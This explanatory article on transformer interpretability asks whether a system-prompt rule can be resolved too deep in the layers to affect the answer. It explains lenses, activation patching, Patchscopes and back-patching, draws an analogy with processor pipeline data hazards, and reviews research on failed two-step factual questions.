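# Can an instruction reach a transformer's layers too late to shape its answer?

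## How information moves through a transformer's layers and how researchers trace it

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current large language models. It converts text into lists of numbers, passes them through a fixed series of processing steps called layers, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Companies that build products on such a model usually steer it with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. Models sometimes ignore these instructions, and one possible reason is the order in which the layers process information.

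A pharmacy's chat assistant might have a system prompt that forbids naming the dose of any medicine. A user asks how much of a painkiller to take for a headache, and the model replies with a figure in milligrams. The reply alone doesn't show why the rule failed. The instruction may have been missing, late or outweighed. It was missing if no layer ever represented the fact that a rule about doses covers a question about "how much to take". It was late if a layer represented that fact only after the critical window, meaning the layers in which the question's tokens take in the context that decides the answer. It was outweighed if it arrived in time but something else had a stronger influence on the answer, such as a trained tendency to answer dosage questions with a number.

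The right fix depends on why the model didn't follow the rule. Rewording the rule may help if the model never connected it to the question. If a competing habit outweighed the rule, the natural remedy is further training against that habit. Neither fix addresses the cause if the conclusion forms in a layer too deep to affect the answer. The conclusion can form late even though the system prompt comes before everything else, because "late" here refers to depth in the layers, not position in the text.

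### Layers and the residual stream

A model works on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token starts as a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. The running total is called the token's residual stream. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the bottom of the stack of layers, the residual stream holds little more than the token's identity. Multiplying it by a fixed "unembedding" matrix at the top gives a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

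A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: the current token's vector yields a query, each token it may look at yields a key and a value, and the better a key matches the query, the more of that value attention adds to the current token's stream. A mask restricts this to the token itself and the ones before it. The feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately, without looking at the others. If $h_j^{\ell}$ is the vector of token $j$ after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ stands for everything that layer $\ell$ computes, one layer does this:

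$$h_j^{\ell} = h_j^{\ell-1} + F_\ell\left(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_j^{\ell-1}\right)$$

The plus sign means that a layer can only add. To remove something an earlier layer wrote, it has to write the opposite.

### What a token can read, and when

All the vectors on the right of that equation carry the superscript $\ell-1$, so a token at layer $\ell$ can use earlier tokens only as they stood after layer $\ell-1$. By the time a model processes the fiftieth token of a reply, it has already taken the tenth through every layer, but the fiftieth token's shallow layers cannot use the results from the tenth token's deeper layers.

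Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, complained that each layer gets lower-level representations of the past "rather than the higher level representations already available". *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), which proposes changing the connections between layers, still describes standard attention the same way. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, draw the transformer as a grid, with tokens from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Arrows run to each block from the blocks below it and below to its left, so no arrow points down.

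This design lets training process all the tokens of a text at once, because no layer has to wait for a deeper layer at an earlier token. It also creates a timing problem. Pipelined processors have a related problem called a data hazard, in which reading or writing values in the wrong order produces a wrong result.

The word "dose" in the pharmacy's system prompt is available to the question's tokens at their first layer, but a conclusion drawn from the rule is not, because the model needs more layers to reach it. In one example, Anthropic's researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, and decoded the middle layers as it copied. Earlier layers yielded "arithmetic" and "math", later ones "nine", and still later ones "seven".

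*Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises work by Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that roughly divides a transformer's layers into four stages. The first layers assemble fragments into entities, the next build up features of the text, later ones turn features into predictions, and the last few sharpen the result. Layer numbers are probably only an approximate guide to where each step happens, because models in the same experiments kept up to 95% of their accuracy after the researchers deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones. The middle layers were especially tolerant of these changes.

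Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a 40-layer model the system prompt's tokens first represent at layer 24 that the rule covers tablets as well as milligrams. Attention can carry this conclusion to the question's tokens only from layer 25 onward. If the information that decides the answer reaches those tokens between layers 12 and 20, the conclusion arrives too late, even though the rule appears at the start of the text. However, the model can also attend from the question's tokens to the rule's words in early layers and work out the consequence there. This takes layers too, but it doesn't require processing at the system prompt's tokens to finish first.

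The system prompt's tokens come before the question and cannot attend to it, so their states would be the same if the user had asked about opening hours. Providers rely on this to reuse those states across requests. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, at every layer, in a key-value cache, so later tokens can use them without recomputing them. According to OpenAI's documentation on prompt caching, requests that begin with the same text can share these stored states, and a developer can "prewarm" the cache with instructions and reference material before a user has asked anything. The cached states may encode the dosing rule, but they cannot encode that this question falls under it. Only later tokens can make that connection: those of the question, those that mark the start of the reply, or those of the reply itself.

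Putting instructions before the input is a design choice, and OpenAI has partly changed it. From GPT-6.2 on, its main programming interface places one kind of instruction, meant only for the current request, after the input, so the instruction's tokens can attend to the question. Developers who want their instructions cached still put them first.

A conclusion reached in a late layer need not ruin a long answer, because the model produces one token at a time and each new token gets its own pass through all the layers. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) distinguishes two channels between tokens. Attention carries information only upward through the layers. The generated token is the only way back down, since it re-enters at the bottom as input, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000$,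 or about 17 bits. A model that begins a reply with "The usual amount is" can still break off and decline, because at each later token it can use the instruction again, along with the words already written. If the whole answer is "yes" or "no", the model has no later token in which to change course.

The extra passes do not move the cached conclusion to an earlier layer. If it sits at layer 24 of the system prompt's tokens, it is still there when the model generates the hundredth token of its reply. But once the model has written "the rule covers tablets too", that conclusion is available to later tokens from their first layer. This is one explanation of why it helps a model to reason in writing before it answers. Mozer and colleagues call such written reasoning a "cop out" for the sort of inference that people make without noticing.

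### Reading a middle layer

To call an instruction late, a researcher has to know at what depth its consequence first appears. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the state of a token at a middle layer and applies the model's final step to it at once:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{\ell}) = \text{LayerNorm}(h^{\ell})\, W_U$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before it. Applying softmax to the resulting logits gives the probabilities the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. In a typical example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and decoding the state of "Tower" at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third.

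The logit lens relies on middle layers storing information in the format that the last layer uses, but they often do not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) documents several failures. On one passage with GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. Averaged over many texts, it also gives some words systematically more probability than the model's real output does. This bias was 4 or 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

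The layer where the logit lens first shows a conclusion may not be the layer where that conclusion formed. If the lens first shows "forbidden" at layer 21, the conclusion may have formed there, or it may have formed at layer 10 and only taken on a readable format at layer 21.

Belrose and colleagues' correction, the tuned lens, puts a learned translation in front of the same formula:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h^{\ell}) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h^{\ell} + b_\ell)$$

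They fit the matrix $A_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ separately for each layer, using ordinary text, to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This removes much of the bias and makes earlier layers legible. They also checked that the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens's output tend to affect the model's own output. But Anthropic's researchers found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output when a problem involves unspoken intermediate steps. Because it is trained to match the final prediction, it learns to predict where the computation will end up rather than read out what the state contains so far. It may therefore show an answer at too early a layer, whereas the plain lens shows it too late.

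Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an intermediate layer's state would shift the final layer's states at that token and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. It finds unspoken steps such as the "nine" above, but its readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the model. Any fitted lens also depends on the text used to fit it, so a depth that shows up under only one lens is suspect. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that at one layer of Ministral-3-8B, Jacobian lenses fitted on English and on Chinese disagreed about the top token for every prompt, while refits in the same language disagreed on at most 10%.

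### Information that is present and information that is used

Information is decodable if an observer can extract it from a state, and causally used if the model's output depends on it. Even a perfect lens would establish only that information is decodable. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where predicting a closing bracket requires knowing which opening bracket it must match. A simple classifier could read each position's nesting depth from the residual stream, but deleting the directions that carried this information barely changed the model's accuracy.

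The researchers then used attention ablation, also called attention knockout, which blocks the link between two tokens so that the later one can no longer receive information from the earlier one. Blocking the single link from a closing bracket to its opener lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. The decodable directions may still have some effect, since a further test suggested that they help attention find the right opener. These are also toy models with one attention head per layer. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a word's appearance in the lens as evidence that the word played any part in the answer.

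Information can also affect the answer in layers where it is hard to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the states for the parts of the image that showed objects changed the answer, although little of the count could be decoded from them. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from those states, but replacing them no longer changed the answer. So finding "forbidden" at layer 30 of the pharmacy's model doesn't show that the rule had any effect, and finding no trace of it at layer 12 doesn't show that it was absent.

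Attention ablation suits questions of timing because it can target a range of layers. Researchers can stop the question's tokens from attending to the system prompt from layer 20 upward and see whether the model still declines to answer. If it does, the information that mattered probably moved in earlier layers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) acknowledges a limitation of this method, which is that information may already have passed between two tokens in layers below the block. It may also have passed through a third token, such as a full stop that attends to the instruction and that the question's tokens attend to later. Ablation can therefore show that a link mattered when blocking it breaks the behaviour, but it shows much less when the behaviour survives.

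### Swapping states between runs

Activation patching replaces an internal state with the corresponding state from another run and checks whether the answer changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The clean run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its states. The corrupted run processes "The Colosseum is in". The patched run processes the Colosseum prompt again, but with one state from the clean run in place of its own. They score the outcome by the logit difference LD, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

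$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the difference is +5 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted one, and that patching the landmark's last token at layer 20 raises it to +3. The score is (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.75, so patching this one state restored three quarters of the preference for Paris. In the real example that Lincroft and colleagues show, patching in the layer-20 state of "Tower" changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", although the logit lens had ranked "France" first for that same state.

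Repeating the swap at every layer and token shows where the information is at each depth. Suppose a patch at the landmark scores 0.75 at layer 20 and 0 at layer 35, while a patch at the prompt's last token scores 0 at layer 20 and 0.95 at layer 35. Then the last token must have picked up the landmark's identity between those layers. Researchers can trace an instruction the same way by swapping between a system prompt that forbids doses and a near-identical one that allows them.

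The direction of the swap affects which components an experiment finds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes denoising, which puts clean states into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, from noising, which puts corrupted states into a clean run to test whether they are necessary. Suppose a model declines to give a dose only when it has two signals, one for the rule and one for the topic of the question. Restoring either signal alone has no effect, so denoising finds neither. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. If either signal is enough by itself, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. Networks also contain backup components that take over when a main component fails. In one study the paper cites, these compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so a component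 can matter much more than its score suggests.

A patching result also reflects only the difference between the two prompts. If both contain a rule against naming doses and differ only in the medicine, patching will find where the model handles the medicine but show nothing about the rule. The method used to corrupt the prompt can also change the apparent depth. When Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the subject's tokens gave a clear peak around layer 16. Swapping in a comparable subject weakened that peak by a factor of two to five. They recommend the swap because noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use.

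*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses patching to get a plain-language description of a token's state. The method takes the state from one prompt and inserts it into a second prompt designed to draw out its content, for instance in place of the X in "Tell me facts about X", and the model continues from there. Applied layer by layer to the last token of "Alexander the Great", the method produced descriptions first of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and finally of Alexander. With a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, the method also recovered the model's eventual prediction better than the logit lens or the tuned lens from layer 10 upward in all four models tested.

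A Patchscope can mislead because the second run keeps computing after the state is inserted. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the later layers can add information that the inserted state did not hold. If a Patchscope on the pharmacy rule at layer 15 yields "this also covers tablets", the model may have produced that conclusion above layer 15 of the second run, and the method would then place the conclusion at too early a layer.

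Finding the layer where a conclusion forms is not enough to show that an instruction failed because it took effect too late. A conclusion that forms after the critical window might have been outweighed even if it had formed sooner. Back-patching is a more direct test. Researchers copy a token's state from a deep layer into a shallower layer of the same run, which makes the conclusion available sooner, and check whether the answer changes.

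## What processor data hazards are and how far the comparison goes

A processor runs a program as a sequence of simple operations, such as loading a number from memory or adding two numbers. (Engineers call these operations instructions, but they are unrelated to the instructions in a system prompt.) A pipelined processor starts each operation before it has finished the previous one. This makes programs run faster, but an operation may need a result that isn't ready yet. This problem is called a data hazard. The standard remedies resemble several fixes that researchers have proposed for transformers.

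### A five-stage pipeline

The University of San Francisco's *Processor Pipeline Hazards* (2025), a set of lecture notes, describes a common design with five stages:

1. Fetch: get the next operation from memory.
2. Read: decode it and read the registers it uses. Registers are small storage slots for the values in use.
3. Execute: do the arithmetic.
4. Memory: load a value from data memory or store one there.
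5. Write: put the result in its register.

Each operation spends one clock cycle in each stage, and a new one enters the pipeline every cycle. With $k$ stages, $m$ operations take $k + m - 1$ cycles if nothing has to wait. A thousand operations take 1,004 cycles in this five-stage pipeline, instead of the 5,000 they would take if each had to finish before the next began.

Suppose a processor runs two operations in a row. The first loads the number 4 from memory into register a2, which holds 0 from earlier work. The second adds 1 to the value in a2 and puts the sum in register a0, so a0 should end up as 5.

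| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | fetch | read | execute | memory | write | | | |
| Add, unprotected | | fetch | read | execute | memory | write | | |
| Add, with stalls only | | fetch | wait | wait | read | execute | memory | write |
| Add, with a stall and forwarding | | fetch | read | wait | execute | memory | write | |

In the unprotected version, the add reads a2 in cycle 3, two cycles before the load writes it. The add gets 0, so a0 ends up as 1, which is wrong even though every component worked correctly.

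The simplest remedy is a stall, in which the processor holds the add back until the new value is in a2. If the processor writes registers in the first half of a cycle and reads them in the second half, the add can read a2 in cycle 5. Forwarding is faster because it uses extra wires to send a result straight to the execute stage, without waiting for the register write. The loaded value is available at the end of cycle 4, so the add can execute in cycle 5 and loses one cycle instead of two. Forwarding cannot remove the remaining one-cycle delay, because the value is not yet available when cycle 4 begins. If the first operation had been an addition, its result would have been available by the end of cycle 3, and with forwarding the second operation could have executed on time.

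A circuit called the Hazard Unit detects these situations by comparing register numbers. If an operation needs a register that an earlier, unfinished operation will write, the circuit forwards the value or stalls the pipeline. If two unfinished operations will write that register, it forwards the more recent result.

Jumps and branches, which send the program to a different place, cause another problem. By the time the processor has computed where a jump leads, it has already fetched the operations directly after the jump. It has to flush them, or turn them into blanks, before they change anything. Many processors also speculate, which means they predict which way a branch will go, continue from there, and flush the work if the prediction was wrong. In an example from Florida State University's course slides, a correct prediction adds no delay and a wrong one adds one cycle.

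### Three kinds of data hazard

Course notes from the University of New Mexico explain that data hazards are named for the order the pipeline has to preserve. The load and the add form a read-after-write hazard because the add should read a2 after the load writes it, but reads it too soon. In a write-after-read hazard, an operation overwrites a register before an earlier operation has read it, so the earlier one uses the new value instead of the old one. In a write-after-write hazard, two operations write the same register and the earlier one finishes last, which leaves the outdated value in place.

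Only read-after-write hazards can occur in the simple pipeline above. According to slides from UMBC, a university in Maryland, every operation reads its registers in stage 2 and writes in stage 5, so a later operation never overtakes an earlier one. The other hazards can occur only when operations vary in how long they take or in which stage they write. On a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, a memory operation can sit in a queue while a newer arithmetic operation overwrites a register that the memory operation has yet to read. According to *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025), the traditional tracking method needs one table for read-after-write and write-after-write hazards and a second, which takes more hardware, for write-after-read hazards.

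### How the hazards map onto a transformer

The comparison with a transformer is an analogy, because a transformer's layers never read a number before it is ready. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) explains that a layer cannot begin until the one below it has finished both its attention and its feed-forward step. However, the numbers a layer reads can still encode incomplete information.

The read-after-write hazard is the closest match to the transformer case. In the 40-layer pharmacy model, a question token that reads the dosing rule at layer 12 gets the rule's state after layer 11, but the conclusion that the rule covers tablets appears only at layer 24. The token has read the right place too early, like the add that read 0 from a2. The LLM Race Conditions Hypothesis attributes some misreadings of ambiguous words to this pattern. Unlike the old value in a2, which had nothing to do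 with the load, the layer-11 state already contains a good deal about the rule and may be enough for a correct answer.

The write-after-write hazard is only a loose match for what happens in a transformer. A new value in a register replaces the old one, but layers only add to the residual stream, so the nearest match is a late layer that adds a larger contribution in the opposite direction. For example, if a middle layer raises the logit for declining by 2 and a late layer lowers it by 3, the net effect is −1. But a processor has this hazard when the wrong operation finishes last, and in a transformer the deeper layer is always supposed to come last. The problem is therefore the relative strength of the contributions, so this case belongs with outweighed instructions rather than late ones.

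An early contribution can also become hard to recognise without any layer opposing it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports an experiment that added a direction to the residual stream before layer 3 and measured whether the resulting change still pointed the same way in later layers. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one, the alignment was 0.89 after one layer and 0.25 after nine. By then, most of the change consisted of the model's response to the added direction.

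Write-after-read fits poorly because a deep layer would have to alter a state before a shallower layer had read it, which no deep layer can do. The key-value cache also keeps separate entries for every layer, so later processing doesn't overwrite them. A layer might cancel information that a deeper layer could have used, which is a little similar, but the two layers would still have run in the intended order.

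How well the remedies carry over depends on whether the provider has cached the system prompt. If it has, forwarding has a fairly close counterpart. Any conclusions from the deep layers already exist when the question arrives, but the question's shallow layers have no connection to them. Recurrent designs add such a connection, and back-patching imitates one in an experiment. If the model instead processes the system prompt and the question together, layer 12 runs for all the tokens before layer 24 runs for any of them. The conclusion does not yet exist when layer 12 processes the question, so, as with the load in cycle 4, only waiting would help.

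A standard transformer cannot stall, because every token goes through the same number of layers, although extra tokens or a second reading of the prompt can provide more processing. It also cannot flush, because it cannot remove a word it has generated from its context. A program running the model can flush the output, for instance by starting an answer while a separate monitor checks the request and discarding the answer if the check fails.

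No published work appears to apply all three types of hazard to a transformer's layers. Hardware designers use the terms literally. *DTX* (Shashank, 2026), for example, describes a chip for training transformers and image generators. Its compiler prevents all three hazards in the chip's memory by marking which operations must wait for others.

Other researchers have borrowed from processor and database design for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. In *TomasuLLM*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) run an agent's likely next tool calls early, in isolated copies of its files. The system keeps a result only if the agent then makes that call and the files the result depended on haven't changed. This made agents about 1.3 times as fast on three coding benchmarks. Yu and colleagues say the analogy is limited because a processor predicts its path through a fixed program, while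 their system has to generate the next action and may prepare one that never occurs.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) studies agents that act on outdated data. In one constructed scenario, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June, but the agent books the flight for 14 June.

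### Fixed timing without a fixed program

Khan's agent goes wrong only if the change arrives during those few seconds, so the fault may appear in one run and not in the next. A transformer's timing doesn't vary like this, because its layers run in a fixed order. If a conclusion forms at layer 24 for a given text, it will form there every time the model runs on that text, apart from small rounding differences. Models often pick the next word partly at random, but this happens after the last layer. Rewording the prompt can move the conclusion to a different layer.

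A processor's program also specifies which operations depend on which, so reading a register too early is an error by definition, but a trained transformer has no such specification. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two models work through a chain of facts in order. It used questions that combine up to four facts and applied Patchscopes to the ones the models had answered correctly. On four-fact questions, Llama 3-8B's final answer became readable at the question's last token at layer 4.2 on average, whereas the first intermediate fact became readable at the question's subject at layer 5.6. The paper did not find this reversal on two-fact questions.

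A model doesn't necessarily use the information that can be read from its layers, so we can't tell from these depths exactly how it reached its answers. But the answers were right, which suggests that an order that looks wrong is not a fault in itself. Liu and colleagues think shallow layers recall many related facts at once and deeper layers select among them.

A transformer has no Hazard Unit either. No component checks whether the state a token reads already includes the conclusion it needs, so the computation continues with whatever the state contains.

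A transformer can be built so that its layers perform steps in a specified order. In *Loom*, Turkcan (2026) calculated all the weights of an eight-layer transformer, without training, so that it runs programs in a subset of C. Layer 1 fetches an operation, and layer 2 decodes it and reads the values it needs. Layer 3 handles indirect reads, where one value gives the location of another. Layer 4 does the arithmetic, and layer 5 writes the result to memory. Layers 6 and 7 determine which operation comes next, and layer 8 corrects small numerical errors. All 22 operations share the subtraction in layer 4. To add $b$ and $c$, for example, layer 2 prepares $-c$ and layer 4 computes $b - (-c)$.

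Each pass through Loom's eight layers runs one operation and finishes before the next pass starts, so data hazards between operations cannot arise. The order within a pass still matters. Loom's STORE operation, for example, needs an address before it can write a value. Layer 2 prepares the address and layer 5 writes the value there. If the address were ready only at layer 6, layer 5 would already have written the value to the wrong place, even if layer 6 computed the address accurately. The address would be late in the same sense as a late instruction in a language model.

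Turkcan could test for such mistakes because every operation has a defined result, and Loom passed all 111 tests. But Loom is an unusual transformer because it has no trained weights, and it has no mask, so every position can attend to every other. It shows that a stack of layers can follow a strict order, but it is not evidence that trained models do. In a language model, researchers have to find the critical window by experiment.

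### How to tell missing, late and outweighed apart

Suppose a 32-layer model answers customers' questions for the pharmacy. It retrieves a page that says, "Customers can return any item within 30 days. The above does not apply to medicines." A customer asks for a one-word answer on whether they can return a painkiller bought last week, and the model replies "yes".

Researchers block attention from the question's tokens to the page in different ranges of layers. Blocking it in layers 10 to 16 changes the answer, while blocking it from layer 17 up has no effect, so the critical window is layers 10 to 16. They also find that the caveat's tokens first represent "customers cannot return medicines" at layer 18. The question's tokens can therefore read this conclusion only from layer 19 onward, three layers after the window closes. At layer 16, they can read the caveat only as it stood after layer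 15, before the model had resolved what "the above" referred to.

If the conclusion had formed at layer 8 and the model had still replied "yes", the caveat would have been in time but outweighed, perhaps by the words "any item". If no layer ever connected "the above" with returns, the caveat would have been missing. In a mixed case, a conclusion that formed at layer 14 would be available for only the last two layers of the window, so it might have some influence but not enough.

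Each explanation predicts a different pattern across several tests:

| Test | Missing | Late | Outweighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode the caveat's tokens at every layer | The conclusion never appears | It first appears at layer 18 | It appears early enough for the window, for example at layer 8 |
| Block attention from the question to the caveat in layers 10 to 16 | Little change | Little change | The preference for "yes" grows |
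| Back-patch the caveat's layer-18 state into layer 9 | Little change | The answer shifts towards "no" | Little change |
| Weaken the influence of "any item" | Any change is the same with or without the caveat | Any change is the same with or without the caveat | The answer shifts towards "no", but only with the caveat present |

These tests should measure the logits as well as the final answer. A caveat that was outweighed might still have reduced the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits from 5 to 2. Blocking the caveat would bring the gap back to 5, but the answer would be "yes" either way, so a researcher who looked only at the answer would conclude that the caveat had no effect.

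Decoding is the least reliable test when the margins are small. The depth at which a lens first shows a conclusion can be wrong by more than the three layers in question, so a caveat that looks late may have arrived in time. Back-patching tests timing more directly, but it also sends the copied state through layers 10 to 18 a second time. That extra processing could complete a conclusion the model had never reached, which would make a missing caveat look like a late one. Researchers can guard against this by checking that the conclusion was present at layer 18 in the original run. They can also back-patch a neutral sentence from the same depth to see whether the intervention changes the answer whatever the sentence means.

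A failed back-patch is weaker evidence than a successful one. Layer 10 normally receives states from layer 9 and may not be able to use information in the format that layer 18 produces. The answer could then stay at "yes" even though the caveat arrived too late.

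## Two-step questions whose second step starts too late

A language model can recall two facts separately and still fail to combine them. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied this failure in *Hopping Too Late* by having models complete phrases such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To reach the answer, Yoko Ono, a model first has to identify the performer as John Lennon, who is the bridge entity, the unmentioned link between the two facts. A model may complete "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly and still get the combined phrase wrong.

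Biran and colleagues attribute this to the model identifying Lennon so late that the remaining layers can no longer find his spouse. A late instruction would fail similarly, but two-step questions are easier to study because the researcher knows which intermediate conclusion to look for.

### Questions that need both steps

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-step queries, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", from Wikidata, an open database of facts. A model could answer one correctly without taking both steps, either by guessing a famous name or by associating "Imagine" directly with Yoko Ono. The researchers therefore tested each model on two shortened versions, "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the query if either produced the right answer. This left between 70,334 and 74,056 queries per model.

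The six models were LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and 70B, and Pythia 6.9B and 12B (sizes in billions of parameters). For each model, the researchers collected two groups of queries. In the first, the model answered both the combined query and its first step correctly. In the second, it answered the query for each single fact correctly but got the combined query wrong, so ignorance of the facts cannot explain the failure. After sampling across types of bridge entity, they had 202 to 595 failures per model.

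Llama 3-8B knew both facts needed for 1,029 of the two-step questions in MQuAKE, the question set that Liu and colleagues used, but it got 420 of those questions (41%) wrong. On four-step questions the share was 59%.

### The depth at which the bridge appears

To find where each step happens, Biran and colleagues applied Patchscopes to the last token of "Imagine", where the model can first identify the performer, and to the final "is", where it has to produce the answer. When LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at "Imagine" at layer 8.9 on average, and the answer became readable at "is" at layer 13.5. When it answered incorrectly, these averages were 11.9 and 17.2.

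They also looked for the depth at which information first passes from "Imagine" to "is". For this they blocked attention between the two tokens in groups of seven layers, and checked whether the bridge had become readable at "is". The averages for all six models are as follows:

| Model (layers) | Bridge readable, correct cases | Bridge readable, failures | Information passes, correct cases | Information passes, failures |
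|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 11.2 | 9.3 |

The bridge appears later in failures than in successes in only four of the six models, and in LLaMA 2 7B the delay is just 0.2 layers. In the other two, LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appears slightly earlier in failures. LLaMA 3 8B has by far the largest delay for its size, so it is the most favourable example for the timing explanation.

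The averages also leave out every case in which Patchscopes never found the bridge. In LLaMA 3 8B, that was 54% of the failures. The bridge may still have been present in those cases, because Patchscopes also failed to find it in 54% of the questions the model answered correctly.

Comparing the bridge's depth with the depth at which information passes gives the timing explanation more support. A late bridge should hurt if the final token has already started taking in information from "Imagine". In the correct cases, the bridge becomes readable before information passes in all six models. In the failures, the order is reversed in LLaMA 2 7B, LLaMA 3 8B and LLaMA 3 70B. However, the researchers used a looser test for failures. For correct cases, blocking attention counted only if it made the answer wrong, but for failures any change in the generated text counted. The looser test may have detected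 information in earlier layers because it was easier to pass.

Some failures may have had another cause. Patchscopes decoded the correct answer from the final token in 33% to 65% of the failures, depending on the model. If the answer was already there, the second step had succeeded and something else outweighed its result. But Patchscopes runs the model a second time to decode the answer, and that run may have completed the step itself.

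### Running the layers again

Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching to test whether an earlier start would rescue the second step. With example layer numbers, it works like this:

1. Run the prompt and save the state of one token at a deep layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same prompt again, but replace that token's state at a shallower layer, such as layer 8, with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and see what the model answers.

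Layers 9 to 20 then process the token a second time, starting from a state that may already identify Lennon. The method needs no extra training, and the researcher doesn't have to tell the model who the bridge entity is.

The researchers tried this at "Imagine" and at the final "is", with many pairs of layers. They counted a failure as repaired if at least one pair produced the correct answer. The repair rate ranged from 32% for LLaMA 2 13B to 66% for Pythia 6.9B, both at "Imagine". For LLaMA 3 8B, it was 39% at "Imagine" and 47% at "is". All four LLaMA models had higher repair rates at "is", which suggests that their failures more often arose late in the process.

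These rates are upper bounds because they use the best pair of layers for each question, and finding that pair requires knowing the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39% of questions would have at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and the chance that a random disturbance produces "Yoko Ono" may be much lower than 0.1%, so this only illustrates how repeated attempts raise the rate. A neutral control patch would show how much of the effect is due to chance.

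The paper also reports that 100% of the correct cases stayed correct, but this result has the same limitation, since it means only that for each case, at least one pair left the answer intact. Biran and colleagues do not present back-patching as a practical fix, and they expect written reasoning to work far better.

The repair rates don't follow the delays in the table either. Pythia 6.9B had the highest rate, although its bridge appeared earlier in failures than in correct cases. LLaMA 3 8B had a delay of three layers, but a lower repair rate than either Pythia model. Back-patching may therefore help for reasons other than timing.

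Liu and colleagues suggest that back-patching strengthens the recall of an answer that was too weak in the shallow layers. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, found evidence for both explanations. In failed cases where they could detect the bridge at the final token, it typically appeared late, around layer 21 in LLaMA 3. They think that in other cases a valid bridge reached the token but was too weak to trigger the second step, and that back-patching amplified it. A weak signal needs a different remedy from a late one, because starting sooner wouldn't necessarily strengthen it.

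### Why a late bridge can be useless

Each layer has its own weights, so a fact stored in one layer may be unavailable in another. A second step that starts late can therefore fail. Suppose a model stores Lennon's marriage in layers 8 to 15. If the prompt names Lennon, the model can look up the marriage in those layers. If the model has to work out that the question is about Lennon, and does so only at layer 18, it has already passed those layers, and the later ones may not hold a copy of the fact.

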